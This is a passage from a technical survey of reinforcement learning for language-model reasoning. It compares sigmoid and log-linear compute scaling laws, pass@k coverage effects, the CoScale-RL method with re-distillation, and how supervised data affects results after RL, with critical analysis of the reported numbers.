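When Khatri and colleagues removed these choices from the finished recipe one at a time, the distinction almost disappeared, with all the versions reaching similar fitted ceilings after 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Going back to the older loss function lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling, and the extra precision made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. The early recipe had been unstable and broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of attempts were running past the token limit. Its low ceiling may have reflected a run that was close to failing, in which case the extra precision fixed a fault without extending what RL can reach.

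### A straight line through the same points

Many runs stop long before the curve flattens, and their data then say little about $A$. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, therefore approximate the rising part of the sigmoid with a line in the logarithm of compute. In the notation of Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, this log-linear law is

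$$R(C)=R_0+B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the fitted line crosses the starting score. Every doubling adds the same number of points, $B_{\text{lin}}\log 2$, and the line never flattens.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested how well each law predicts later training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute.

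The two laws were nearly indistinguishable within the fitted range. For the second copy on AIME 2024, the sigmoid accounted for 98.7% of the variation in scores and the line for 98.1%. But the sigmoid had a ceiling of 46.6%, just above the 46.2% the model had already scored at step 200. The line rose 6.6 points with each doubling, which would take the score past 100% after about eight more doublings.

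The additional training did not settle which law is better. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the copy trained on both subjects levelled off. The sigmoid matched the second copy's late scores better on the mathematics tests, on a planning test and on average. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and the average of five tests, but less reliable for programming and planning, where scores fluctuated more.

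The fitted ceilings were much less reliable than the short-range predictions. For the mathematics-only copy on MATH-500, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value allowed. For the other copy on LiveCodeBench, it was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in steps. The same run can't have two ceilings, so at least one of these numbers is an artifact of the fitting procedure.

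A mathematical model in the same paper offers a reason why both laws fit. It treats training as a gradual rise in the probability of choosing a strategy that works. Over a short stretch of that rise, a sigmoid and a line are both close approximations. The model is simplified because it assumes a single training problem, but it explains why a good fit is weak evidence that a ceiling exists or of where it lies.

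Researchers with data from a stable run can therefore reasonably predict the effect of about one more doubling of compute if the model, recipe and training problems stay the same. The prediction is safest for problems like those in training, or for an average over several tests. Estimating the performance ceiling requires a run that has visibly begun to flatten, and even then the estimate may not apply to other tests. In Khatri's experiments, runs with small batches kept improving on problems held out from the training set after they had stopped improving on outside benchmarks.

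A forecast for one base model does not apply to another. Shen and colleagues pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out lines of play, and then trained them by RL on chess puzzles. The models' ranking by pretraining loss almost perfectly predicted their ranking by score after RL, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.99 at the highest RL compute. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The same pattern held on mathematics problems for 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

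### Coverage as training continues

Both laws describe average accuracy, which can rise without any gain in coverage. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared RL-trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their base models at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models were ahead at small $k$ but fell behind their base models at large $k$, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. The distilled model described earlier did not fall behind its base model. On AIME 2024, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

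Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to AIME problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Of the six problems they could judge clearly, five had at least one sound solution.

They also tracked one 7-billion-parameter model over a longer training run on 2,000 competition problems, with 8 rollouts per problem. The scores below are for 821 other problems from the same collection.

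| Updates | Passes over the problems | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | about 10 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | about 19 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | about 29 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 updates raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than a point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered coverage by more than 4. Most of the loss in coverage therefore came from continuing to train on the same problems after pass@1 had nearly stopped rising.

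*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan et al., 2026) found the same sequence in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of RL described here. Between the 5th and 20th pass over about 7,500 problems, average pass@1 on two outside tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Their explanation starts from the formula for the coverage of a single problem,

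$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,$$

where $p$ is the success rate per attempt. Raising $p$ from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts pass@256 from 23% to 40%. Raising it from 12.5% to 100% changes pass@256 by less than one part in a trillion. If a problem produces even one success in a group of eight, its success rate is probably high enough that further training can't add to its coverage at 256 attempts. But each update on it still makes the model favour the solutions it already writes most often, and this can push out rare solutions that other problems need.

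They tested this by updating the model only on problems where all eight rollouts failed. With ordinary GRPO, the model would learn nothing from these problems, but they gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so the model still learned to avoid its wrong attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Updating only on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the model's existing success rate on those problems.

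The evidence that RL need not shrink coverage is stronger than the evidence that it can expand it. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 by 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 0.2 on Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics problems, and left it unchanged on OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems. It gained 10 points on AIME 2025, which is three problems. During ordinary RL, the model also solved some problems that the base model had failed. However, a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some problems would appear to become solvable even if the model had not changed.

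The choice of prompt can create a similar illusion. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) examined a model that can answer with or without a thinking phase. The trained model seemed to have gained a lot of coverage when compared with the untrained model in its no-thinking mode. But when both used the thinking prompt, pass@256 on the harder MATH problems stayed within 0.4 points of its original value after 100 steps of RL. Most of the apparent gain came from RL restoring reasoning that the prompt had suppressed.

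### Gains and losses on individual problems

Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured coverage at 1,024 attempts and found both increases and decreases after RL. Their models have 12 and 14 billion parameters, more than the small models discussed here. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RL on mathematics.

| Test | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, after | Pass@1,024, before | Pass@1,024, after |
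|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

Several of these differences mean little. The two AIME results conflict, but each depends on only two problems, and three of those four problems were solved only one to three times in 1,024 attempts. GPQA is multiple-choice, so a model guessing at random would get nearly every question right at least once given enough attempts. The base model's 100% may therefore reflect varied guessing, and a more consistent model could lose coverage on GPQA without losing any ability.

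The BoxNet result is harder to dismiss. In BoxNet, a model plans moves that bring coloured boxes to their targets, and the model solved 17 more of the 100 problems after training on mathematics alone. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model still solved all 16 problems it had solved before, plus 14 new ones, although its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one of the new problems, it went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. In one comparison, the base model's plan moved only one of three boxes, while the trained model's plan delivered all three.

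Losses can be just as large. On one CodeContests problem, the Qwen base model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the inputs first, which made the calculation fast enough. The copy trained on mathematics and programming never solved the problem because all of its programs ran out of time. Training still raised pass@1 on the whole test from 19.7% to 31.6%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues had a language model sort solutions to 240 questions by method, using 16 solutions per question from the base model and 16 from the mathematics-trained copy. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained copy, but 12.7% of the trained copy's solutions used a method absent from the base model's 16. On one programming question, 11 of the trained copy's solutions used binary search, while all 16 base solutions compared pairs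 of positions directly.

A route counts as absent if it appears in none of the base model's 16 sampled solutions, so it may be absent by chance. A route that the base model takes 5% of the time would be missing from 16 solutions 44% of the time. Comparing two separate sets of 16 base solutions would show how much of the 12.7% is due to chance, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. The fall in the number of routes is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 routes.

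### What counts as new ability

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues, much like Yue and colleagues, that without outside exploration RL can only use, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking the base model contains every solution. The claim can be tested only with a limit on the number of attempts, and the BoxNet problem with 749 successes is evidence against it, at least when that limit is 1,024.

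*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* presents a theory in which RL only reweights existing strategies, but coverage can still rise or fall. If training on one kind of problem makes a rare strategy more common, the model may start to solve other problems that need it. But the model can lose the ability to solve those problems in practice if training favours a competing strategy. Pass@k therefore shows which problems a developer can expect the model to solve in k attempts, but not whether RL created the ability or made a very rare one usable.

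Chess positions have few legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could look more directly at the probabilities, estimating how likely the model was to choose each move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also lifted some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it strengthened wrong moves as well. These effects partly cancelled out. Pass@16 improved for the smallest model tested, with 20 million parameters, and stayed nearly flat for the larger ones, while pass@1 rose at every size.

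These models have at most 1 billion parameters, but they reason in chess moves, so their coverage may behave differently from that of language models. Most of the evidence on small models that reason in text comes from 7-billion-parameter models, where ordinary RL improved pass@1 but lowered coverage when it continued for many passes. NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model is a reported exception. Khatri and colleagues report that about 16,000 GPU-hours of training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The model trained on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and if its base model rarely solved some of them, RL had room to extend coverage, as it did on BoxNet.

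## Scaling solutions and rollouts together

Training on teacher solutions can help a model occasionally solve a problem it could not solve before, and RL can then make those successes frequent. CoScale-RL, which Chen and colleagues published in January 2026, alternates between the two on Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct. Accuracy on the combinatorics and probability problems in MATH-500 rose from 24.7% to 40.7%, while neither RL alone nor supervised training on several solutions per problem raised it. But the experiment also changed several other things, and it used almost the same number of rollouts per problem as the ordinary RL runs it outperformed.

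### The training loop

The loop starts with about 4,700 problems, all labelled unsolvable, and a model that has already learned to write long reasoning traces. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Add teacher solutions for every unsolvable problem and fine-tune the model on them.
2. Sample 20 attempts at each of these problems. Those with an accuracy between 5% and 70% count as solvable and go on to RL.
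3. Sort the solvable problems by accuracy, split them into groups, and run RL on each group separately. If a group fails or stops improving, raise its number of rollouts per problem.
4. Collect about 100 of the latest correct rollouts for each problem that RL has not left below 5%, and fine-tune the model from before the RL stage on all of them together. This step, re-distillation, merges the separate runs into one model.

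Problems with a success rate above 70% count as solved, and problems that fall below 5% go back for more solutions. Twenty attempts measure this rate only roughly, since one success is already 5%. If one success is enough, as the paper's pseudocode implies, a problem with a true success rate of 2% has a 33% chance of entering RL.

Chen and colleagues had the budget for three iterations.

| Iteration | New solutions per unsolvable problem | Total solutions added | Solvable problems | Problems re-distilled |
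|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 273 | 216 |
| 1 | 2 | 8,764 | 402 | 333 |
| 2 | 8 | about 22,600 | 1,291 | not reported |

In iteration 0, RL lifted 178 of the 273 problems above 70% and left 57 below 5%. The jump in iteration 2 fits the idea that harder problems need more solutions. But the model had also been through two more rounds of training by then, so the extra solutions may not explain the whole jump. About 70% of the problems never became solvable, even with up to ten teacher solutions each.

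Training in stages can make a model forget what it learned earlier, so the final model started again from the initial one. It made 12 passes over the 30,000 teacher solutions, then 4 passes over 98,000 correct rollouts saved from the RL runs. At 100 rollouts per problem, these would cover about 980 problems. After a short warm-up, the final model learned only by imitation, and RL never updated its weights directly.

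### Merging separate runs through their solutions

Splitting the problems into groups lets a developer restart a failed run without losing the others and choose a group size for each level of difficulty, but it produces a separate model for every group. Larger developers face the same drawback when they train one expert per subject. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), leading laboratories often train such experts separately and combine them afterwards because RL on several subjects at once suffers from interference.

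Chen, Gao and Wu introduced re-distillation in an earlier paper, *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning* (2025). It assumes that the correct solutions an RL-trained model writes contain most of what the model learned. Two other groups have tested this assumption.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by RL on the 7,500 MATH training problems, which raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 62.6% to 74.8%. They then fine-tuned the base model on up to eight correct solutions per problem. It reached 74.2% when the solutions came from the RL-trained model, nearly matching RL, but only 63.4% when they were its own. Correctness alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, and RL must have changed the solutions in some useful way. Fine-tuning the RL-trained model on its own correct solutions didn't improve accuracy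 further (74.4%), which suggests that re-distillation preserves a gain but doesn't add to it.

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every batch from 1,000 steps of RL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They then trained fresh copies of the base model on the saved rollouts without separating correct from incorrect ones. Repeated training on the last batch alone, 0.1% of the rollouts, brought a copy within one percentage point of the RL-trained model on each of three tests. Order mattered when they used all the rollouts. In reverse order, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 57% to 70%, then fell back to 57% as training approached the earliest rollouts. This supports the choice in CoScale-RL to keep only the latest solutions.

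A model with 360 million parameters, closer in size to the one in CoScale-RL, needed more data. On school mathematics problems, its average gap to the RL-trained model was 5.2 points after training on the last batch, 3.0 after the last five, and 0.9 after the last fifty. Sheng and colleagues also combined two specialist models, one for mathematics and one for logic puzzles, by training a single copy on the last batch from each run. This copy kept most of both abilities and usually balanced them better than averaging the two models' weights did.

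The merging step in CoScale-RL is therefore plausible, but Chen and colleagues report no scores from before and after it. They merged many runs on closely related problems, where one group's solutions could help or interfere with another's.

### The main results

For comparison, Chen and colleagues built a second supervised dataset of about 32,000 problems with one solution each. The solution-dense dataset has about as many solutions (30,000) but only 4,700 problems, an average of six to seven solutions per problem. They trained a model on the single-solution dataset and used it as the starting point for several RL methods, including GRPO, SAPO (which replaces the hard limits on each update with gradual ones), and their version of Khatri's ScaleRL. The table shows pass@1 in per cent. The mathematics tests contain only combinatorics and probability problems.

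| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | OpenMath-Reasoning | OlymMATH | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.29 | 6.0 |
| RL only | 20.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 8.6 |
| SFT, several solutions per problem | 23.2 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 0.24 | 5.4 |
| SFT, one solution per problem | 17.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.51 | 5.8 |
| One solution, then GRPO | 16.7 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 0.46 | 8.4 |
| One solution, then SAPO | 20.2 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 8.8 |
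| One solution, then ScaleRL | 19.1 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 0.29 | 5.4 |
| CoScale-RL | 40.7 | 7.6 | 14.2 | 1.26 | 6.8 |

Two more baselines, COMPASS and SpeedControl, steer an RL-trained model while it writes its answers. They scored 17.0% and 20.6% on MATH-500, and the better of them reached 6.8% on AMC, not far below CoScale-RL's score.

CoScale-RL scored highest on all four mathematics tests. Ordinary RL after single-solution training roughly doubled accuracy on AMC and OpenMathReasoning, but every model in that family stayed below the original on MATH-500. Supervised training alone improved scores little, perhaps because the solutions were too long for such a small model.

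The gain did not carry over to Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles. The score rose from 6.0% to 6.8%, which is less than the standard deviation of either score (1.1 points), and several of the ordinary RL runs scored higher. CoScale-RL seems to have made the model better at one branch of mathematics but not at reasoning in general.

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 3.76 times over the original model. This is the mean of four ratios:

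$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{40.7}{24.7}+\frac{7.6}{2.1}+\frac{14.2}{2.6}+\frac{1.26}{0.29}\right)\approx 3.77.$$

The small difference from 3.76 comes from rounding. A mean of ratios gives most weight to the tests on which the original model scored close to zero. OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, contributes a ratio of 4.3, although accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. With 29 problems and 128 attempts at each, the two scores correspond to about 11 and 47 correct answers out of 3,712. The model could reach the higher score by solving just one problem in a little over a third of its attempts.

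Averaging the scores before taking the ratio gives 7.4% for the original model and 15.9% for CoScale-RL, which is 2.1 times as high. Weighting each of the 302 test problems equally gives 6.3% and 17.3%, a ratio of 2.7. This ratio is higher because two-thirds of the problems come from OpenMathReasoning, the same collection as the training problems. The improvement is large by any of these measures. CoScale-RL's average score is also about twice that of SpeedControl, the baseline with the best average (8.1%).

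The tests are also small. The MATH-500 subset has 54 problems and the AMC subset 19, so the gains amount to about nine problems on MATH-500 and one on AMC. The published standard deviations, such as 1.6 points for CoScale-RL on MATH-500, match what one gets by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They don't include the uncertainty from having so few problems or the variation between training runs. The gain on the 200 OpenMathReasoning problems, equivalent to solving 23 more of them, is stronger evidence of a real improvement, at least on problems like those in training.

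### The missing run

The obvious reading of the table, which Chen and colleagues share, is that several solutions per problem prepare a model for RL much better than one does. The next table groups the average scores on the four mathematics tests by supervised data and by what followed the supervised training.

| Supervised data | Nothing further | Ordinary RL (GRPO for the single-solution model) | CoScale-RL's full procedure |
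|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.9 | not run |
| One solution per problem | 5.8 | 7.0 | not run |
| Several solutions per problem | 7.3 | not run | 15.9 |

No experiment, including those in the appendices, applied ordinary RL after training on several solutions per problem. A score near 16 would have shown that the gain came from the data, and a score near 7 that it came from the rest of the procedure, which includes sorting problems by difficulty, separate RL runs, repeated rounds and re-distillation.

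More rollouts per problem are an unlikely explanation. The appendix lists 20 to 40 for the main CoScale-RL run and 32 for GRPO, SAPO and ScaleRL. The baselines used 4,096 rollouts in each update, while each CoScale-RL group started with 800. The main experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether large groups help.

The comparison doesn't hold total compute constant either. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of RL steps for either side, so the total rollouts could differ greatly. The supervised training was unequal. The final CoScale-RL model processed about 750,000 solutions, counting repeats, while the single-solution model processed about 380,000 before RL, if "the same settings" means 12 passes for both. CoScale-RL also began with a warm-up that used 920 solutions to ten problems and ran 60 RL steps, which the baselines' starting model did not have.

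The problems in the two datasets may also differ in quality. After removing proofs and overlong solutions, Chen and colleagues had about 5,000 suitable combinatorics and probability problems from OpenMathReasoning. The single-solution dataset needed about 27,000 more from the same collection, and they don't explain which part of it these came from or whether they passed the same filters. If the extra problems were worse, the comparison favours the solution-dense dataset for a reason unrelated to the number of solutions.

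### Runs that come close

The closest substitute for the missing run is an experiment in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026). They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 7,408 school mathematics problems with one solution each, and another on 463 of those problems with 16 solutions each, so both datasets had 7,408 solutions. Both copies then received the same RL. The copy trained on fewer problems scored about 7% higher in relative terms, averaged over six mathematics tests, and it scored higher at every number of attempts $k$, from low to high.

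This comparison measures accuracy on new problems after RL, unlike the comparison of 90 and 1,800 problems in CoScale-RL. It supports the claim that solution-dense data is the better preparation, but the two datasets differed in more than density. The model wrote the 16 solutions under instructions to use particular methods, such as working backwards, and a reward model chose the best of up to 128 attempts for each method. The single solutions were ordinary correct samples. Better selection or more varied methods could explain part of the 7%.

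The effect is also much smaller than the one in CoScale-RL, whose average score is 15.9, compared with 7.0 for GRPO after single-solution training. The models, problems and solution lengths are too different for a direct comparison. Still, it would be surprising if solution density alone more than doubled the score in one experiment and added 7% in another, so some of the CoScale-RL gain probably comes from its other changes.

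RRV and colleagues also found a possible link between the number of solutions and the number of rollouts. With groups of 16 rollouts, the copy trained on 16 solutions per problem had an average pass@64 of 48.1% after RL, compared with 47.6% for 64 solutions and 44.2% for RL without supervised training. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with groups of 8 rollouts, training on 8 solutions per problem was best or about as good as training on more. The researchers suggest that a group works best when it is large enough to cover the methods the model has learned. If so, a developer would have to increase solutions and rollouts together.

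The half-point lead of 16 solutions over 64 is weak support for this, and no experiment varied the group size for a single model. Random sampling also doesn't cover the methods evenly. If a model chose among 16 methods with equal probability, 16 rollouts would contain about 10 different ones on average, compared with about 14 if it chose among 64. So more methods increase the variety within a group, even when the group can't include them all.

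A study of Countdown puzzles leaves the same gap as CoScale-RL. In each puzzle, a model has to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 8,000 of these puzzles with up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 solutions each. On 135 new puzzles, pass@1 was 12.0%, 22.1%, 33.3% and 29.3%, respectively. The runs with more solutions also had more training examples, but a four-solution run that apparently had only as many examples as the one-solution run still reached 31.0%. In this study, training on several solutions per puzzle clearly helped on new puzzles, even though a program had written the solutions from templates.

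They then ran 500 steps of GRPO from the four-solution model, so dense supervised training was followed by ordinary RL. By the end, the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of how varied its choices are, had fallen to 0.085, a sign that the model was again concentrating on few solutions. They report no other results from this run, including accuracy, which would have helped to fill the gap.

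### One AIME problem and eight variants

The clearest case of solutions and rollouts working together in CoScale-RL is the AIME 2025 problem about a regular 24-sided polygon. With 50 teacher solutions and 50 RL steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct's accuracy on this problem rose from zero to 80%.

The answer is always the same number, so the model could have memorized it. To check this, Chen and colleagues changed the number of corners to 26, 28 and so on up to 40. The model solved some of these eight variants before training on them. After 80 more RL steps with 64 rollouts per variant, its accuracy was above 80%.

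Only the result from before the additional RL shows transfer, and the paper gives no figure for it except that it was above zero. The 80% is a score on the training problems, each of which the model had attempted 5,120 times.

The variants also differ in difficulty more than their description as "harder" suggests. In a polygon with $M$ corners, take all the segments that join corners $k$ places apart, and let $g$ be the greatest common divisor of $M$ and $k$. The segments form $g$ closed loops with $M/g$ corners each. A loop with an even number of corners allows two ways to pair them up, and a loop with an odd number allows none. The diameters add one more way, so the answer is

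$$1+\sum_{\substack{1\le k<M/2\\ M/g\ \text{even}}}2^{g}.$$

For 24 corners this gives 113. For 40 corners it gives 1,153, and the calculation involves several kinds of loop. But for 26, 34 and 38 corners, every even $k$ gives odd loops and contributes nothing, every odd $k$ contributes 2, and the answer is half the number of corners. These three variants are easier than the original, and the early successes may have come from them.

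They can't account for the final score. Even if the model solved all three every time, it would have to average at least 68% on the other five to reach 80% overall. So it had learned either the general method or several more answers. Testing it on a polygon with 42 corners, without further training, would help show which.

### More rollouts for harder problems

Chen and colleagues also found that, on ten problems, matching the number of rollouts to difficulty worked better than using 80 for every problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed each of these problems in 4,000 attempts, so they first trained it on 920 solutions to them. They then sorted the problems into four groups by accuracy and gave each group its own RL run, with 40, 80, 80 or 160 rollouts per problem. The learning rate was the same in every run, so by their efficiency formula, the hardest problems had the lowest ratio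 of learning rate to rollouts.

Most of the difference comes from two hard problems, which account for 20 points of pass@16 because the set is so small. All the scores are for training problems, as in the AIME demonstration.

The main text describes total compute as identical, but the appendix calls the match "a rough estimate" because the groups finished learning at different steps. Training in separate runs may itself have helped. It apparently produced four specialist models that each had to learn only two or three problems, while the single baseline model had to learn all ten, with possible interference between problems. Four separate runs with 80 rollouts per problem would have shown how much of the gain came from splitting up the problems.

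The number of rollouts can be matched exactly within a single run. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts problems by difficulty during training and varies the rollouts for each level, but keeps the average per problem the same as in the uniform baseline. Any gain then has to come from the allocation, because the total number of rollouts and the number of models stay the same.

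*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (Yu, Jang and Yu, 2026) gives better evidence for matching rollouts to difficulty. In nine GRPO runs, Yu, Jang and Yu trained models on easy, medium or hard problems with 4, 8 or 16 rollouts per problem, then tested them on three separate benchmarks. More rollouts raised average accuracy slightly at every level of difficulty. But coverage at 256 attempts rose with more rollouts only after training on hard problems. It peaked at 8 rollouts for medium problems and fell with more rollouts for easy ones. Yu, Jang and Yu attribute the fall to the model settling into a few familiar solutions, which helps on easy problems but fails on harder ones.

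Their runs with more rollouts also used more compute, so the gains on hard problems don't show that the extra rollouts justified the extra compute. The loss on easy problems is more informative, because coverage fell there despite four times as many rollouts. This supports using small groups for easy problems, as CoScale-RL does, although its own ten-problem test can't separate the effect of the small groups from that of training in separate runs.

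## What kind of supervised data prepares a model for reinforcement learning

A better score after supervised training doesn't always mean a better model after RL. For AceReason, Liu and colleagues gave the same RL on mathematics problems to two 7-billion-parameter models, trained on the fifth and seventh of their supervised datasets. The model trained on the larger dataset started RL 6.6 points ahead on AIME 2024 and finished 1.6 points ahead, a lead that could be due to sampling noise. Its lead in programming, which this RL didn't cover, also shrank, from 5.5 points to 1.6.

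Liu and colleagues still conclude that a stronger supervised model ends up stronger after RL, as long as the RL works well. The better model did finish with the highest score, and RL didn't close every gap. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model started 9 points behind the better AceReason model and was still well behind after RL.

The settings of the RL run, such as the sampling temperature, can matter as much as a moderate difference in the data. Sampling temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. In one stage of RL, a temperature of 0.85 led to 67.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 64.6% at 0.6 and 65.3% at 1.0. As a rule of thumb, Liu and colleagues recommend a temperature that keeps the entropy of the model's outputs near 0.3.

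Training that lowers a model's score can still prepare it for further RL. The first stage of AceReason's RL limited attempts to about 8,000 tokens, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6% as its attempts became shorter. After a second stage with twice that limit, accuracy rose to 56.7%, while a copy that skipped the first stage levelled off at 51.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the tight limit teaches the model to reason more concisely, which leaves room for harder problems.

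### Measurements that predict the score after RL

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, looked for a better predictor of a model's score after RL than its score before RL. They trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO, using more than a million GPU-hours, and averaged scores over seven mathematics tests. In one set of runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pass@1 after SFT accounted for only 43% of the variation in the final scores.

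Repeating supervised data can raise a model's score before RL without raising its score after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B, which is somewhat larger than the small models discussed here, kept improving before RL through four passes over the same solutions, but its score after RL stopped rising after two. A little repetition still helped, since in most experiments two passes over half the examples gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

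Training on the shortest examples raised scores fastest before RL, but after RL those models scored well below models trained on a random selection. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but gains little new reasoning. The models in this study have 8 and 12 billion parameters, so the result doesn't contradict the case for training models of 3 billion parameters or fewer on shorter solutions.

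Two other measurements, pass@64 and the loss on solutions held out from the supervised data, predicted the models' ranking after RL much better. A higher loss predicted smaller gains from RL. The table shows how closely each measurement's ranking matched the ranking after RL, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What varied in supervised training | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
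| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of solutions | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | – |
| Choice of solutions | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | – |

The last two rows have no loss values because each dataset came from a different source, and losses on different kinds of text aren't comparable.

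Pass@64 gives much more weight than pass@1 to rare successes, which RL can make frequent. A problem that a model solves in 4 of 256 attempts contributes 0.016 to pass@1 but about 0.69 to pass@64. RL can also raise coverage above its pre-RL level. In AceReason's full RL recipe, coverage at 128 attempts rose by another 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and 5 points on the newer version of LiveCodeBench.

Ranking the models was easier than predicting their scores after RL. Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the ten Mistral models that differed in training data and number of passes over it. On average, pass@64 explained 57% of the variation in the other half's scores, but this figure varied widely with the split. They also kept only the best result from at least four RL runs for each recipe, so the predictions apply to the best of several runs rather than to a single run.

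The ranking tests also leave out Qwen3-4B, the only model in the study with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Supervised training raised its score substantially, but after RL, most of the supervised versions scored lower than the copy that had skipped supervised training. The best version had trained on a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest solutions. Every run had a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which may have been too low for some long traces.

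### Choosing solutions by route

If coverage before RL matters this much, supervised data that contains several ways of reasoning might be better preparation than data that repeats one. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested this by choosing two datasets of equal size from the same pool, one with varied routes and one with similar routes. To compare routes, they gave each solution a fingerprint:

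1. Fixed rules split the text into steps and label each one, for example as a computation, a deduction, a check or a return to an earlier idea. Most of the fingerprints use 10 to 18 labels.
2. A program counts the labels and the transitions between them. It also arranges the steps in a tree, where exploring an alternative opens a new branch and backtracking returns to an earlier point.
3. The program turns these counts and the shape of the tree into a list of several hundred numbers or more, puts them on a common scale, and often compresses the list to 96 numbers.

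Two solutions are far apart if their lists differ a lot. To build the diverse set, Zhang and colleagues first sort the fingerprints into clusters and give each cluster a share of the budget in proportion to its size. In each cluster, they start with the solution closest to the cluster's average. They then repeatedly add the solution

$$i^*=\arg\max_i \min_{j\in S}\lVert \phi_i-\phi_j\rVert,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the fingerprint of solution $i$ and $S$ is the set already chosen. Each new solution is therefore the one farthest from its nearest neighbour in the set. The similar set contains the solutions closest to the average of the whole pool or subject.

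Suppose each fingerprint is a single number, a cluster holds five solutions at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the budget is three solutions. The average is 4.4, so the diverse selection starts with 2, then adds 10 and 0. The similar selection takes 2, 1 and 0.

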